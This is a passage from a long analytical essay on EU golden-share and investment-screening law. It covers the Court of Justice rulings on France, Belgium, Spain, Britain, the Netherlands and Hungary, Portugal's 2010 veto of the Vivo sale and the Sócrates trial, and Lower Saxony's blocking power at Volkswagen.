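The two countries' criteria differed less in wording than their cases did in outcome. The French minister was to protect the national interest, and the Belgian minister was to protect the national interest in the energy sector. A Belgian minister who wanted to block a deal for electoral reasons could probably have found an energy argument for doing so, but would have had to find it within three weeks. A judge could then have compared that argument with the government's published energy policy and the company's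 plans for its pipes, whereas a judge reviewing a French refusal would have had little to compare it with.

The vetoes also covered different things. The Belgian minister could influence what happened to certain pipes and storage tanks, whereas the French minister could decide who could own a large part of Elf. The French power was much more useful for doing favours, because existing managers and rival bidders both have a strong interest in keeping particular buyers out, and they would have had to persuade only the minister.

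### The conditions for a lawful veto

Taken together, the judgments of 4 June 2002 set four conditions for a veto that restricts the movement of capital:

1. It must serve a legitimate public interest and apply to all nationalities alike. If the government relies on public security, there must be "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". A purely economic aim is not enough. Portugal had pleaded the state's financial interests, and the Court answered that such grounds can never justify a restriction.
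2. The decision-maker must follow "objective, non-discriminatory criteria which are known in advance to the undertakings concerned".
3. The veto must be proportionate. It has to be suitable for its purpose and "must not go beyond what is necessary in order to attain it". If a milder measure would do the same job, the government should use that instead.
4. Anyone affected by a refusal "must have a legal remedy available to them", and the review must be effective.

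The second and fourth conditions come from a passage on prior approval in the French judgment. The judges did not ban prior approval, but they required governments to justify it more strongly, because letting companies act first and objecting later may achieve the same aim with less interference.

A court can apply all four conditions without working out what the minister was thinking. In the hypothetical case of the steel plant, it could ask whether protecting one production line required keeping the whole plant open. If not, the refusal would go too far, even if the minister had cared about the submarines and not the votes. This avoids having to prove a motive, which was hard in the Westminster case. The drawback is that a minister with a purely electoral motive will pass the test if the security argument is good.

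### Spain, Britain and the Netherlands

The Court applied the same conditions a year later in *Commission v Spain and Commission v United Kingdom* (2003). A Spanish law of 1995 required prior approval for mergers, break-ups and other major decisions at five privatised groups. For two of them, the tobacco company Tabacalera and the commercial bank Argentaria, the requirement failed the first condition because they did not provide public services. For the other three, the oil company Repsol, the electricity company Endesa and the telephone company Telefónica, the aim was legitimate but the law set no conditions on officials' discretion. Companies could apparently sue, but the judges pointed out that Spanish courts had no sufficiently precise criteria for reviewing a refusal. The scheme was due to expire after ten years, but this did not help Spain's case.

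Before the judges decide a case, an adviser called an advocate general may propose an answer. In this case the advocate general, Ruiz-Jarabo, recommended dismissing the action against Spain, according to a European Court of Justice press release of February 2003. The judges did not follow his recommendation on Spain, but they agreed with him on Britain.

The British case concerned BAA, a privatised company that owned several international airports. Its articles capped any holding at 15% of the voting shares and required the government's consent before it could wind itself up or sell an airport. The transport secretary held the special share and could transfer it only to another minister, according to the Law Gazette's *Golden shares*. The British government argued that these were ordinary private company rules and did not restrict access to the market, but the judges disagreed. Because the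 government had expressly chosen not to argue that the rules served the general interest, the judges never considered whether the state might have had a good reason to control the sale of an airport.

The consent clause on Rolls-Royce's nuclear business sets no deadline and lists no grounds, so it would fit these conditions badly. The Court will not rule on it, because Britain has left the EU. Even for members, the treaties have a separate exception for essential security interests, which might cover submarine reactors.

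The European Court of Justice's *Joined Cases C-282/04 and C-283/04* (2006) dealt with special shares in the Dutch telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG. As with BAA, the Court ruled against the rights even though they were written into the companies' own articles of association. The state had to approve mergers, demergers and dissolution in advance, and the judges were concerned that "a series of very important management decisions" depended on the state, as an extract in Opinio Juris' *Case of the Month Commission v Netherlands* (2006) shows. On the day of the judgment, the Dutch government said it would speed up talks on cancelling its share in the postal company, by then called TNT, according to European Sources Online's *EU court says TNT ‘golden shares’ illegal* (2006).

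According to *Recent golden share cases in the jurisprudence of the Court of Justice*, the European Commission concluded in a 2005 staff paper that special rights for the state were lawful "only exceptionally and under strict circumstances". Later Court judgments dealt with the golden share Portugal used to veto the Vivo sale in 2010 and with Lower Saxony's blocking power at Volkswagen.

### A Hungarian gravel pit and investment screening

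Governments that could no longer rely on golden shares could still use investment screening laws, which let a minister or agency block the purchase of a company in a sensitive sector even if the state holds no share in it. Unlike a golden share, which covers one company, such a law can cover every company in a sector.

The case that tested such a law arose when Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of concrete building materials, wanted to buy Janes és Társa, a Hungarian company that quarried gravel, sand and clay. Xella's German parent belonged to a Luxembourg company, which belonged indirectly to a company in Bermuda, which ultimately belonged to an Irish citizen. Hungary's innovation and technology minister prohibited the purchase, saying that ownership from Bermuda would in the longer term endanger supplies of raw materials to builders, particularly in the quarry's region.

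Xella challenged the decision in a Hungarian court, which asked the European Court of Justice for guidance. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023), the European court called the prohibition a "particularly serious restriction" on freedom of establishment, the right to set up or control a business in another member state. It said that supplies of oil, telecommunications and energy could count as fundamental interests of society, but a regional supply of gravel could not. It also doubted that this purchase could create a serious threat.

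Hungary could not rely on the EU's 2019 screening regulation either, because it covered direct investments from outside the EU and Xella was an EU company, whoever ultimately owned it. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023) notes an exception for investors who use an EU company to get around the rules. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta had taken a view more favourable to Hungary, that EU law did not, in principle, prevent a country from screening foreign investment that came through an EU company, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice advocate general interprets EU law on screening direct investments*.

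Xella is more useful than the 2002 cases for judging how the test deals with misuse, because it concerned an actual refusal by a minister. CEE Legal Matters' *Nothing is cast in concrete except for the free movement of capital* suggests a possible motive, observing that most governments would like a thriving construction industry dominated by national champions and smaller local firms. The judges did not need to decide whether the minister had that motive, because his stated reason was too weak to justify the refusal.

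### The screening rules of 2026

EU lawmakers have since closed the gap that Xella exposed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) also covers purchases through an EU company that a foreign investor controls, so it would cover a buyer controlled by a Bermuda company. Every member state must have a screening system, as the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) explains. The main rules apply from 17 January 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *New EU Regulation on the screening of foreign investments* (2026), and the 2019 regulation stays in force until then.

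Foreign buyers will need prior authorisation in listed sectors, including military goods, semiconductors, voting systems and critical energy networks. The list also covers companies that develop general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category in the EU's AI Act. It does not include gravel, but countries may add other sectors.

The regulation incorporates much of the Court's test. Its preamble repeats the requirement of a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, and its articles list factors to consider, such as the supply of critical inputs and the protection of elections. The buyer must have a chance to respond before a refusal and an effective remedy in court afterwards. A country may prohibit a purchase only if it cannot deal with the risk in another way.

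On other points, ministers have more room than the Belgian minister had:

- The initial review may take 45 days, and the regulation leaves the length of any in-depth investigation to national law.
- If a purchase did not need prior authorisation, the authorities can still open a case for at least 15 months after completion, and national law may extend this to five years. The Belgian minister had 21 days.
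- Besides the listed factors, a country may weigh any other information it considers relevant.
- The minimum requirements include no express duty to give the buyer written reasons, although national law may supply one. If other member states or the Commission have commented on a case, they are entitled to a summary of the main reasons.

Authorities may also approve a purchase on conditions, which can include "measures to ensure the continuation of business activities". The conditions are supposed to address a security risk, but this one could look much like a promise to keep a factory open. A minister who wanted that promise for electoral reasons could ask for it during the review, and a buyer in a hurry might well agree.

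The preference for prior authorisation is a clear change from 2002, when the judges counted its absence in Belgium's favour. The lawmakers argue that a foreign buyer can get sensitive technology or data as soon as a deal closes, and that a later objection cannot undo this. Their argument is convincing for a chip designer but would have been much less so for Belgium's pipelines, which stay in place whoever owns them.

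The lawmakers also treat a foreign government's golden share in a foreign buyer as a warning sign, because it may show that the government controls the buyer. The purchase may then have to go before the other member states and the Commission. US Steel could conceivably face that question if it tried to buy a European company in one of the listed sectors.

### Investors, citizens and the way round the Court

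This case law is commonly criticised for protecting investors rather than citizens. The conditions concern what buyers and companies can know in advance and how they can challenge a refusal. They hardly mention the people who depend on the gas or work at the plant. Elected ministers lose discretion so that investors face less uncertainty. Davies quotes a Financial Times comment on the 2003 judgments that even in essential services "the state's role has to be the absolute minimum". Someone who thinks privatisation went too far could read that comment as a complaint.

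The reply is that the Court left governments free to protect citizens, provided they could explain how a veto would do it. Belgium kept its shares because it had tied them to the gas supply. Written reasons are also useful to voters, not only to investors. The reply is persuasive for refusals but much weaker for consents. If a minister lets a buyer take over a gas network in return for investment in a marginal district, the minister has not restricted the movement of capital, and the buyer has no reason to sue. The Court's conditions do not help gas customers who think the minister should have refused. Under the 2026 regulation, trade unions and civil society groups can at least send information to the authorities in confidence. Rival companies can do the same, which gives them a way to hinder a bid.

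Critics also say, with some justification, that the judgments changed little, because governments can reach the same ends through screening laws. Italy's conditions on the UniCredit bid are one example. A screening law that covers whole sectors also lets a government intervene in more companies than a few golden shares did.

But the two tools overlap only partly. Screening applies when someone buys a company, so it gives a minister no say when existing owners decide to close a plant, except through conditions attached to an earlier purchase. The EU regulation also covers only buyers under foreign control, and countries that go further, as Italy did, still have to satisfy the Court's conditions. Xella shows that judges will apply those conditions to a screening decision, at least if the buyer is willing to challenge it in court. Many buyers probably are not, since a deal can collapse long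 before a court rules.

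## Portugal's veto of the Vivo sale in 2010

Unlike the governments in most of these cases, Portugal's was using its golden shares when the European Court of Justice ruled on them. On 30 June 2010 it used its shares in Portugal Telecom to block the €7.15 billion Vivo sale, and the Court ruled against the shares eight days later. Portugal Telecom and the buyer still agreed on a sale before the end of July, at a slightly higher price. Prosecutors have since charged José Sócrates, then prime minister, with taking money to favour the Espírito Santo banking group, one of Portugal Telecom's large shareholders. He denies it, and his trial was still going on in November 2026.

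### The shares and the bids

Portugal created Portugal Telecom in 1994 and privatised it in five stages from 1995, according to the European Court of Justice's press release *Das Halten von „golden shares“ an Portugal Telecom durch den portugiesischen Staat* (2010). The state kept 500 class A shares out of almost 900 million shares. These let it veto any change to the company's articles of association, as well as decisions in certain other areas, according to *The European Court of Justice Declares That the Portuguese Government's Golden Shares* (2010), a law firm's note on mmmm.es. The company also needed the state's votes to elect a third of its directors, including the chairman.

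It was unclear whether Portugal's veto covered the sale of a foreign business. The question became urgent in May 2010, when the Spanish company Telefónica bid for Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo, Brazil's leading mobile operator. The two companies each owned half of Brasilcel, a holding company that owned about 60% of Vivo. Telefónica raised its offer three times before it acquired Portugal Telecom's half.

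| Date in 2010 | Telefónica's price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | €5.7 billion | Portugal Telecom's board refused |
| 1 June | €6.5 billion | The board called a shareholder vote |
| 29 June | €7.15 billion | Shareholders accepted, and the government vetoed the sale |
| 28 July | €7.5 billion | The companies agreed, and the government did not object |

Telefónica also owned 10% of Portugal Telecom, so it was on both sides of the deal. It sold most of that stake in June because it feared it would not be allowed to vote, according to *EU rules against Portugal's use of golden share in Brazil deal*. *An Iberian falling out*, a journal account of the dispute, reports that the Portuguese financial regulator decided Telefónica still controlled the votes attached to the shares it had sold.

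The government first tried to get other shareholders to vote against the sale. Three days before the meeting, Connectivity Business News' *PT shareholder told to vote against Vivo bid* (2010) reported that the government had told one shareholder to oppose it. After the final offer, the government asked the state-owned bank shareholders to do the same. But holders of just under 70% of the shares voted, and 73.9% of the votes favoured the sale, according to Telecompaper's *Portugal govt blocks Vivo sale to Telefonica*. The owners of about half the company had thus voted to sell. The state then blocked the sale by casting its 500 special votes against it.

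### Sócrates's reasons

Sócrates said that the government had acted "in the national interest", Hatton (2010) reported in *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*. According to CIOL's *Portugal blocks Vivo sale, court battle looms*, he had argued for weeks that Vivo gave Portugal Telecom a strategic position in a fast-growing, Portuguese-speaking market, and that the company should remain international. Portugal is small, so its largest telephone company had little room to grow at home. A government could reasonably worry that the company would shrink into a local business or become a takeover target after selling its best foreign asset.

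These aims, however, were industrial and economic. They had little to do with the security of the telephone network, since the sale would not have interrupted phone service in Portugal.

News reports differ on whether the veto came as a surprise. domain-b's *Portugal blocks Telefonica's bid to buy Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo* (2010) recalled that Sócrates had earlier threatened to block the sale, whereas CIOL reported that the government had given no sign before the vote that it planned to use its veto. Both could be right if he had made his opposition plain without saying how far he would go. Portugal Telecom's chief executive, Zeinal Bava, had expressly said the state would not invoke the golden share, according to Connectivity Business News. After the veto, the chairman, Henrique Granadeiro, said the board had been convinced the share "wasn't applicable in this situation", according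 to Fierce Network's *Portuguese government blocks Telefonica bid*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

The lawyer who chaired the shareholder meeting, António Menezes Cordeiro, accepted the veto as valid. He told reporters that "the golden share is not illegal". The board was less certain and decided to ask for legal opinions.

### The judgment of 8 July

The European Commission took Portugal to court over the shares in 2008, long before Telefónica's bid, so the judges in Case C-171/08 were not reviewing the Vivo veto. They ruled that the shares were "an unjustified restriction on the free movement of capital", as Expatica's *EU court says Portugal wrong to wield telecom veto* reported. The state's influence over the company was out of proportion to its holding.

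Portugal had argued that it might need the shares to keep the telephone network running in a crisis, such as a war or a terrorist attack. The judges said it had not explained how the shares would help. They also applied the test from the 2002 cases and found no criteria for when the government could use its powers. The only condition in Portuguese law was that the national interest had to require the creation of such shares. France had lost its veto over Elf because of similar wording.

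The ruling obliged Portugal to change its law to comply with it, but it did not cancel the vote of 30 June, and the government left its veto in place. The day before the judgment, Telefónica had renewed its offer until 16 July, according to RTTNews' *EU court rules Portuguese government's golden share in Portugal Telecom illegal*. Portugal Telecom asked for more time, Telefónica refused, and the offer lapsed.

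By then each side had a reason to settle. Telefónica had a strong judgment to support a challenge to the veto, but a challenge might have taken years, and it would have had to run Vivo in the meantime with a partner it had fallen out with. The Portuguese government could still use its veto, but probably not for much longer.

### The deal with Telefónica and Oi

On 28 July 2010 Telefónica agreed to pay €7.5 billion for Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo. On the same day Portugal Telecom announced that it would buy about 22% of Oi, a large Brazilian telephone company, for roughly €3.7 billion. The government then dropped its opposition. Sócrates had publicly asked for Portugal Telecom to stay in Brazil, and he could now say that it had.

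Portugal kept its golden shares for a year after the Court ruled against them. In May 2011 it took a bailout from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, and Sócrates's outgoing government agreed to the creditors' deadline of the end of July for giving up the state's special rights in listed companies. The new government of Pedro Passos Coelho abolished these rights on schedule, and the company's shareholders removed them from its articles.

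### What the veto gained, and for whom

The veto's effect on the price is unusually easy to estimate because shareholders had already accepted €7.15 billion. Portugal Telecom would have sold at that price without the veto, so the veto brought it €350 million more, or about 5%. Telefónica had earlier raised its bid by €1.45 billion while the board was holding out and shareholders were waiting to vote. It may have offered some of that money because it feared government opposition, but it was also trying to win over the shareholders, and the bids do not show how much each motive mattered.

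The extra €350 million went to the company, and so indirectly to all its ordinary shareholders, including the three-quarters of those who voted who had wanted to accept less. Banco Espírito Santo, the group's main bank, owned about 8%, so its share was about €28 million before tax. The state's 500 shares entitled it to almost nothing, although the state-owned bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos owned about 7%. The buyer paid the extra money, whereas in the earlier example of bargaining over a plant, the company paid for the politician's consent.

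The government's own gain was Portugal Telecom's investment in Oi. It is less clear whether the veto caused this, because Portugal Telecom could have spent the money from Vivo on another Brazilian company without government pressure. But shareholders might well have preferred the cash. They received about €1.5 billion of it in special dividends.

The exchange failed to keep a strong Portuguese company in Brazil. Portugal Telecom had given up its half of the holding company that controlled Vivo, Brazil's leading mobile operator, and bought a minority stake in Oi, a weaker company with large debts. Portugal Telecom and Oi agreed to merge in 2013. In 2014 it emerged that Portugal Telecom had lent €897 million to Rioforte, a holding company of the Espírito Santo group, and that Rioforte could not repay the loan. Banco Espírito Santo collapsed that summer. Portugal Telecom's shareholders had to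 accept a much smaller share of the merged company, and Oi sold the Portuguese telephone business to the Altice group in 2015. Oi filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2016.

Sócrates has argued that his golden share might have prevented this. He told the court in July 2025 that Portugal Telecom had kept just over 30% of its spare cash with the bank while he was in office and more than 90% between 2012 and 2014, according to *Portugal* (2025), a report by the Portuguese news agency Lusa. He accepted that managers decided where to invest the cash but said that "government oversight was very important", and that the golden share would have made it easier. His argument is not very convincing, because a veto over shareholder resolutions gives a government no say in where the treasurer deposits money. The state's role in choosing directors might have helped, but the state had that role for years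 while the company built its ties to the bank. His own government had also signed the promise to abolish the shares.

### The charges about Portugal Telecom

In the criminal case, Operação Marquês, prosecutors charged 28 people and companies on 9 October 2017. In the Ministério Público's official summary, *Operação Marquês. Acusação*, they allege that Ricardo Salgado, who ran Banco Espírito Santo, ordered payments for Sócrates from offshore companies in the group. In return, they allege, Sócrates used his position as prime minister to support Salgado's strategy for Portugal Telecom, in which the bank was a shareholder.

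According to the prosecutors, the money passed through foreign accounts controlled by a businessman, Hélder Bataglia, under fictitious contracts, and other people then held it for Sócrates. They say more than €24 million built up in Switzerland between 2006 and 2009, some from the Espírito Santo group and the rest from two unrelated sources, a construction group and a holiday resort. They also describe a payment in 2010 and 2011 disguised as the lost deposit on a building in Angola. Bava and Granadeiro, the managers who had said that the golden share would not or could not apply, face charges of taking Salgado's money too.

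The prosecutors' summary does not mention the Vivo veto. The link comes from what Sócrates said in court. According to Lusa, he said the prosecutors believe that Salgado asked him to use the golden share against the sale, and he called this "unfounded". He also mocked the idea that his government had spent months publicly opposing a sale that it secretly wanted. His general defence is that his government ended Portugal Telecom's monopoly and that the competition authority fined the company heavily, which would make little sense if the aim had been to reward its shareholders.

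Sócrates also says that his former finance minister, Fernando Teixeira dos Santos, told investigators about a phone call from Salgado on the morning of the shareholder meeting. In this account, Salgado told the minister that he favoured the sale and that the government could benefit from not using its golden share. If that is accurate, Salgado was arguing against the veto that Sócrates used a few hours later. The defence wanted the court to hear the minister's earlier statements, but the prosecutors objected and the court refused.

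### What courts have decided so far

Judges have disagreed about whether the Portugal Telecom charge should go to trial. CSM's *Processo n.º 122/13.8TELSB- "Operação Marquês"* (2021), the decision as published by Portugal's judicial council, records that in April 2021 an investigating judge declined to send that charge or the other corruption charges against Sócrates to trial. The Lisbon appeal court reversed most of this decision on 25 January 2024. Notícias ao Minuto's *Supreme Court dismisses Socrates' request to remove judges* (2024) reported that the appeal court restored almost the whole indictment, including the charges against Bava and Granadeiro.

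Defendants then challenged the appeal ruling. One argued that two of the judges, who had moved to other courts in September 2023, no longer had the power to decide the case, according to the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça's *Recurso n.º 122/13.8TELSB.L1-O.S1* (2025). In May 2024, the appeal court rejected that argument and the Supreme Court rejected Sócrates's request to remove two of the judges.

The trial began in July 2025 with 21 defendants and more than 650 witnesses. Sócrates faces 22 counts, three of them for corruption, according to Lusa (2025). In November 2025 the presiding judge, Susana Seca, suspended the hearings so that Sócrates could find a new lawyer, and warned that some charges might soon lapse because of their age. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reported, after asking the court, that these were corruption charges about the holiday resort, not Portugal Telecom.

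Several events in 2026 helped the defence without settling the main question:

- In June a court ordered the Portuguese state to pay Sócrates €15,000 for maladministration of justice in the case, according to Executive Digest's *Operação Marquês* (2026).
- In September Teixeira dos Santos and two other former ministers testified and rejected almost all of the alleged wrongdoing, as reported by Godinho (2026), in *TGV, Venezuela e Vara na Caixa*. All three had served under Sócrates, so the court may treat their evidence with some caution.
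- In October the judge in a separate money-laundering case against him agreed with his lawyers and sent the file to the main trial. Rosa and Godinho (2026), in *Sócrates. Julgamento do processo principal da Operação Marquês arrisca-se a ser suspenso?*, discussed whether this might halt the main proceedings.

In the same month, Seca refused to end the case against Salgado, criticised the prosecutors for wasting time and scheduled 78 more sessions for 2027 (Godinho, 2026, *Juíza recusa extinguir processo a Ricardo Salgado*). *A última testemunha da acusação a Sócrates* (Cabrita, 2026) reported that by early November the prosecution had one witness left, the tax inspector Paulo Silva. Silva had spent four months giving evidence in an earlier banking case, so a verdict was probably a long way off.

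No court has found that Salgado paid Sócrates, that Sócrates favoured him over Portugal Telecom, or that money played any part in the Vivo veto. The appeal court's ruling means only that there was enough evidence to hold a trial. In a separate case, a Lisbon court found that Salgado had a corrupt agreement with Manuel Pinho, a minister in Sócrates's government until 2009, to promote the Espírito Santo group's interests, according to RTP Madeira. Pinho and his wife received about €4.9 million. That makes it easier to believe that Salgado would pay a minister, but it is not evidence that he paid Sócrates, and Pinho had left office a year before the veto.

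### A national bargain or a private one

The simplest explanation of the veto is that Sócrates was bargaining for what he said he wanted. He had opposed the sale in public for weeks, he tried to defeat it through the state-owned banks before using the golden shares, and he allowed it on the day that Portugal Telecom found another business in Brazil. The new business turned out badly, but governments often make poor investments in good faith, so the outcome is not evidence against his motives in 2010.

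The private explanation holds only if Salgado wanted a veto, and the evidence on that conflicts. A large shareholder who hoped for a higher price could gain from a veto, since he could vote to sell and let the government force another round of bidding. But with Telefónica's offer due to expire and the Court about to rule, he would have been risking the whole deal for a modest gain. The bank stood to gain about €28 million from the increase that eventually came, and to lose its part of a €7.15 billion sale if Telefónica withdrew. The telephone call that Sócrates describes is also evidence against this explanation, unless Salgado made it to hide a different request.

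The timing of the alleged payments is not decisive either. Most of the money that prosecutors describe had reached Switzerland by 2009, before Telefónica made its bid. That money could have paid for earlier help, such as support against Sonaecom, a Portuguese company that tried to take over Portugal Telecom in 2006 and 2007. The alleged payment in 2010 and 2011 is closer in time to the Vivo sale, but that does not show what it was for. On the public evidence, the private explanation is therefore weaker for the veto than for Portugal Telecom's affairs in general, where the court has much more to examine.

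The two explanations are also compatible, since a prime minister could want a Portuguese company in Brazil and be glad to help a banker who profited from the delay. Outsiders had little basis for telling them apart, because Portuguese law did not require the government to state on 30 June what would make the sale acceptable. "The national interest" was broad enough to justify both the June refusal and the July consent. If Sócrates had written in June that Portugal Telecom must keep a substantial business in Brazil, outsiders could have compared the Oi purchase with that condition four weeks later.

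## Lower Saxony's blocking power at Volkswagen

The German state of Lower Saxony has a large investment in Volkswagen, unlike Portugal, which had almost no money in the company whose sale it vetoed. Lower Saxony holds 11.8% of the carmaker's capital and 20% of the votes, and a 1960 federal law makes those votes enough to block the biggest shareholder decisions. The state also has two seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In 2026 management needed the board's approval for a plan to cut tens of thousands of jobs and possibly close four German plants, two of them in Lower Saxony.

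*Explainer-Volkswagen Law*, by Steitz and Waldersee, traces the arrangement to the company's beginnings. The Nazis built the main factory at Wolfsburg partly with assets taken from trade unions, and they used forced labour there. After the war the British, who were responsible for the plant, put the company under public trusteeship. When it became a joint-stock company in 1960, the federal parliament passed the Volkswagen Law to protect it from outside influence. Germany later described the law as a settlement in which workers and unions gave up their claim to own the company in return for protection against any dominant shareholder.

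### How a fifth of the votes blocks a decision

Volkswagen has voting ordinary shares and non-voting preferred shares. Porsche SE, the investment company of the Porsche and Piëch families, holds a majority of the votes but less than a third of the capital.

| Shareholder | Capital | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Porsche SE | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Lower Saxony | 11.8% | 20% |
| Qatar | 10% | 17% |
| Others | 46.3% | 9.7% |

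For major decisions, such as changing a company's articles, German law normally requires three quarters of the capital represented at the shareholder meeting. The Volkswagen Law requires more than four fifths. Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes, so it can always block these decisions at Volkswagen. If every voting share takes part and all the other shareholders vote in favour, the motion gets exactly 80% and fails. If some of them stay away, the state holds an even larger fraction of the votes present.

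Under the normal rule, the other shareholders could outvote Lower Saxony by 80% to 20% at a full meeting. The state could block a motion on its own only if fewer than 80% of the votes were cast, because its 20% would then be more than a quarter of the votes cast.

Lower Saxony can also stop the other shareholders from removing the higher threshold. The federal government and the state agreed at the outset that the company's articles should contain it too (gesetze.legal's *§ 5 VwGmbHVtr*), and removing it from the articles would take more than 80%.

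As a shareholder, Lower Saxony bears part of the cost of keeping a plant open, so it has some reason to care about that cost, but the other shareholders pay almost nine tenths of it.

### The alliance on the supervisory board

Shareholders do not normally vote on closing a factory, so disputes over jobs mostly go to the supervisory board, where employee representatives hold ten of the 20 seats. The Volkswagen Law requires a two-thirds majority of the board, or 14 votes, to build or move a production plant. Seven members can therefore block such a decision, and the employee representatives can do so without the state. The law does not mention closures, so it is debatable whether the rule covers a plant that runs out of cars to build.

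Most other decisions need only a simple majority. On a large German board, the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote in a tie, so ten employees usually lose to ten united shareholder representatives. At Volkswagen, the state's two members can decide which side wins if everyone else votes with their own side, because they can give the employees 12 of the 20 votes.

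The state's premier, Olaf Lies, a Social Democrat, and its education minister, Julia Willie Hamburg of the Greens, hold those two seats. In September 2026 Sebastian Lechner, leader of the state's opposition Christian Democrats, demanded that Hamburg give up her seat, but she declined. Lechner argued that the board needed expertise and not a division of seats between parties, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *CDU fordert Rückzug der Kultusministerin*.

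### What the Court struck down and what Germany kept

The original law strengthened the state's position in two other ways. No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes. If that cap still applied, Porsche SE's 53.3% would count for no more than Lower Saxony's 20%. The federal and state governments could also each appoint two board members, as long as each owned any shares.

The European Commission challenged the law, and on 23 October 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in Case C-112/05. The Court's press release, *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007), lists the voting cap, the 20% blocking minority and the board seats as the provisions at issue. The judges objected to the first two in combination. The high threshold let public authorities block decisions with a smaller investment than company law usually requires, and the cap stopped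 other investors from gaining influence in proportion to their investment. As with France's veto over Elf, the Court needed to find only that these rules could deter investors from other member states.

Germany argued that the law only reproduced a private agreement, but the judges answered that parliament had turned that agreement into law. Germany also argued that the law protected Volkswagen's workers, but it could not explain why their protection required public authorities to have "a strengthened and irremovable position" in the company. The judges noted that workers already had their own seats on the board.

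Germany then repealed the voting cap and the statutory right to appoint board members, but kept the 80% threshold. The government argued in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Überführung der Anteilsrechte* (2008) that the Court had condemned the cap and the threshold in combination, so removing the cap was enough. The bill added that the company's articles could still give shareholders a right to appoint board members. *Das VW Gesetz vor dem EuGH*, by the Bundestag's researchers, went further and argued that a company's articles cannot infringe the free movement of capital because they are not a state measure. That argument was doubtful, because the Court had already ruled against rights in the articles of BAA and KPN.

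The Commission thought Germany had done too little. It complained that the threshold remained and that Volkswagen's articles repeated the disputed provisions, according to EUbusiness' *VW law guide*. It went back to the Court and asked for a penalty of €282,275.20 a day, Agence Europe reported.

In October 2013 the Court dismissed this second action, Case C-95/12. It held that the 2007 judgment had found the threshold unlawful only in combination with the voting cap, so Germany had complied by repealing the cap (Hamilton, 2013). It rejected the complaint about the articles as inadmissible. Ciechanowicz (2013), in *Germany will uphold the veto over Volkswagen’s strategic decisions*, concluded from the ruling that Germany could keep its veto, which was right in practice. But the Court had decided only whether Germany had obeyed the earlier judgment, and it has never ruled on whether the 80%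 threshold would be lawful by itself.

That question would be difficult for Germany. Lower Saxony is formally just a shareholder casting its votes, so unlike the Belgian energy minister, it can refuse for any reason without explaining why.

The law has had its largest effect on takeovers. According to Just Auto, it was a barrier to Porsche's attempt to take over Volkswagen in 2008. The bid failed, and Volkswagen later bought Porsche's car business. The Porsche and Piëch families still gained a majority of Volkswagen's votes, which they can use now that the cap has ended, but they need Lower Saxony's support for any decision that falls under the 80% rule.

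### The closure dispute of 2024

In September 2024 Volkswagen's management threatened to close factories in Germany and ended a 30-year-old job protection agreement (Fortune, 2024). The unions offered savings of €1.5 billion. They proposed cutting dividends and bonuses and putting planned pay rises into a fund to cover possible layoffs and shorter shifts. Management called the offer insufficient, and workers walked out in early December (Fortune, 2024).

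Later that month the two sides agreed to cut up to 35,000 jobs in Germany, one of the largest job cuts in the company's history, according to a timeline on Euronext. The head of the works council, Daniela Cavallo, defended the deal, saying it avoided plant closures and compulsory redundancies. WSWS (2026), a socialist website that opposed the deal, called this a lie because production in Dresden had since stopped and production in Osnabrück would end in about a year. Cavallo's claim about closures is true only if a plant that no longer makes cars still counts as open.

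### The overhaul of 2026

The agreement lasted about 18 months before management wanted to go much further. In June 2026, news leaked that management was considering cutting up to 100,000 jobs in total, roughly double the number already planned, closing four German plants, and legally separating the passenger car and components divisions.

The supervisory board rejected the plan on 9 July by 12 votes to seven, two company sources told Reuters (More and Amann, in *Volkswagen revamp plan blocked by labour opposition, sources say*). One seat was vacant, and the employees and the state together had exactly 12 of the 19 votes, so Lower Saxony presumably voted against the plan. Even if the state's two members had sided with management, the plan would have lost by ten votes to nine. The state had tried to broker a compromise during the meeting, and one source said it had planned to put forward its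 own proposal but dropped the idea.

The company's public statement that day, *Executive Board Presents Future Plan*, mentioned neither the vote nor any closures. According to a newspaper published by the Volkswagen Works Council (2026), chief executive Oliver Blume confirmed on 13 July that the company could not promise competitive work for the plants in Emden, Hanover, Zwickau and Neckarsulm after 2030, and that a further 50,000 jobs would have to be cut. In August the German broadcaster DW cited reports that Lower Saxony was refusing to approve the plans.

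Management then considered bypassing the supervisory board. Under Article 111 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act, managers can ask shareholders to approve something the supervisory board has refused. Employees have no vote at a shareholder meeting. According to Reuters' *Explainer-Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?*, such a resolution needs three quarters of the votes cast, and a company's articles cannot set a higher threshold.

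Porsche SE and Qatar together hold 70.3% of the votes. If every shareholder had voted and Lower Saxony had opposed them, they would have needed roughly half of the remaining 9.7%. If none of the small shareholders had voted, they would have had 77.9% of the votes cast, enough to win.

It was unclear whether the Volkswagen Law would have stopped them. Article 111 prevents a company's articles from raising the threshold, but the 80% rule is also in a federal law. However, that law applies to decisions that require three quarters of the *capital represented*, while Article 111 requires three quarters of the *votes cast*. Management could have used this difference to argue that 75% was enough, and Lower Saxony could have gone to court. The separation of the two divisions was more likely to fall under the 80% rule, so management considered putting it to a separate vote.

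On 3 September the state government publicly warned Volkswagen against undermining the law and the employees' rights on the board, as *Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported. The supervisory board unanimously approved a revised plan the same day.

| | Management's plan in June | Agreement of 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | About 50,000 more cuts, up to 100,000 in total | About 50,000 more cuts worldwide |
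| **Four plants** | Possible closure | No closure decided; a concept due by the end of June 2027 |
| **Separating the divisions** | Legal carve-out | Not approved; a proposal on group structure due in 2027 |

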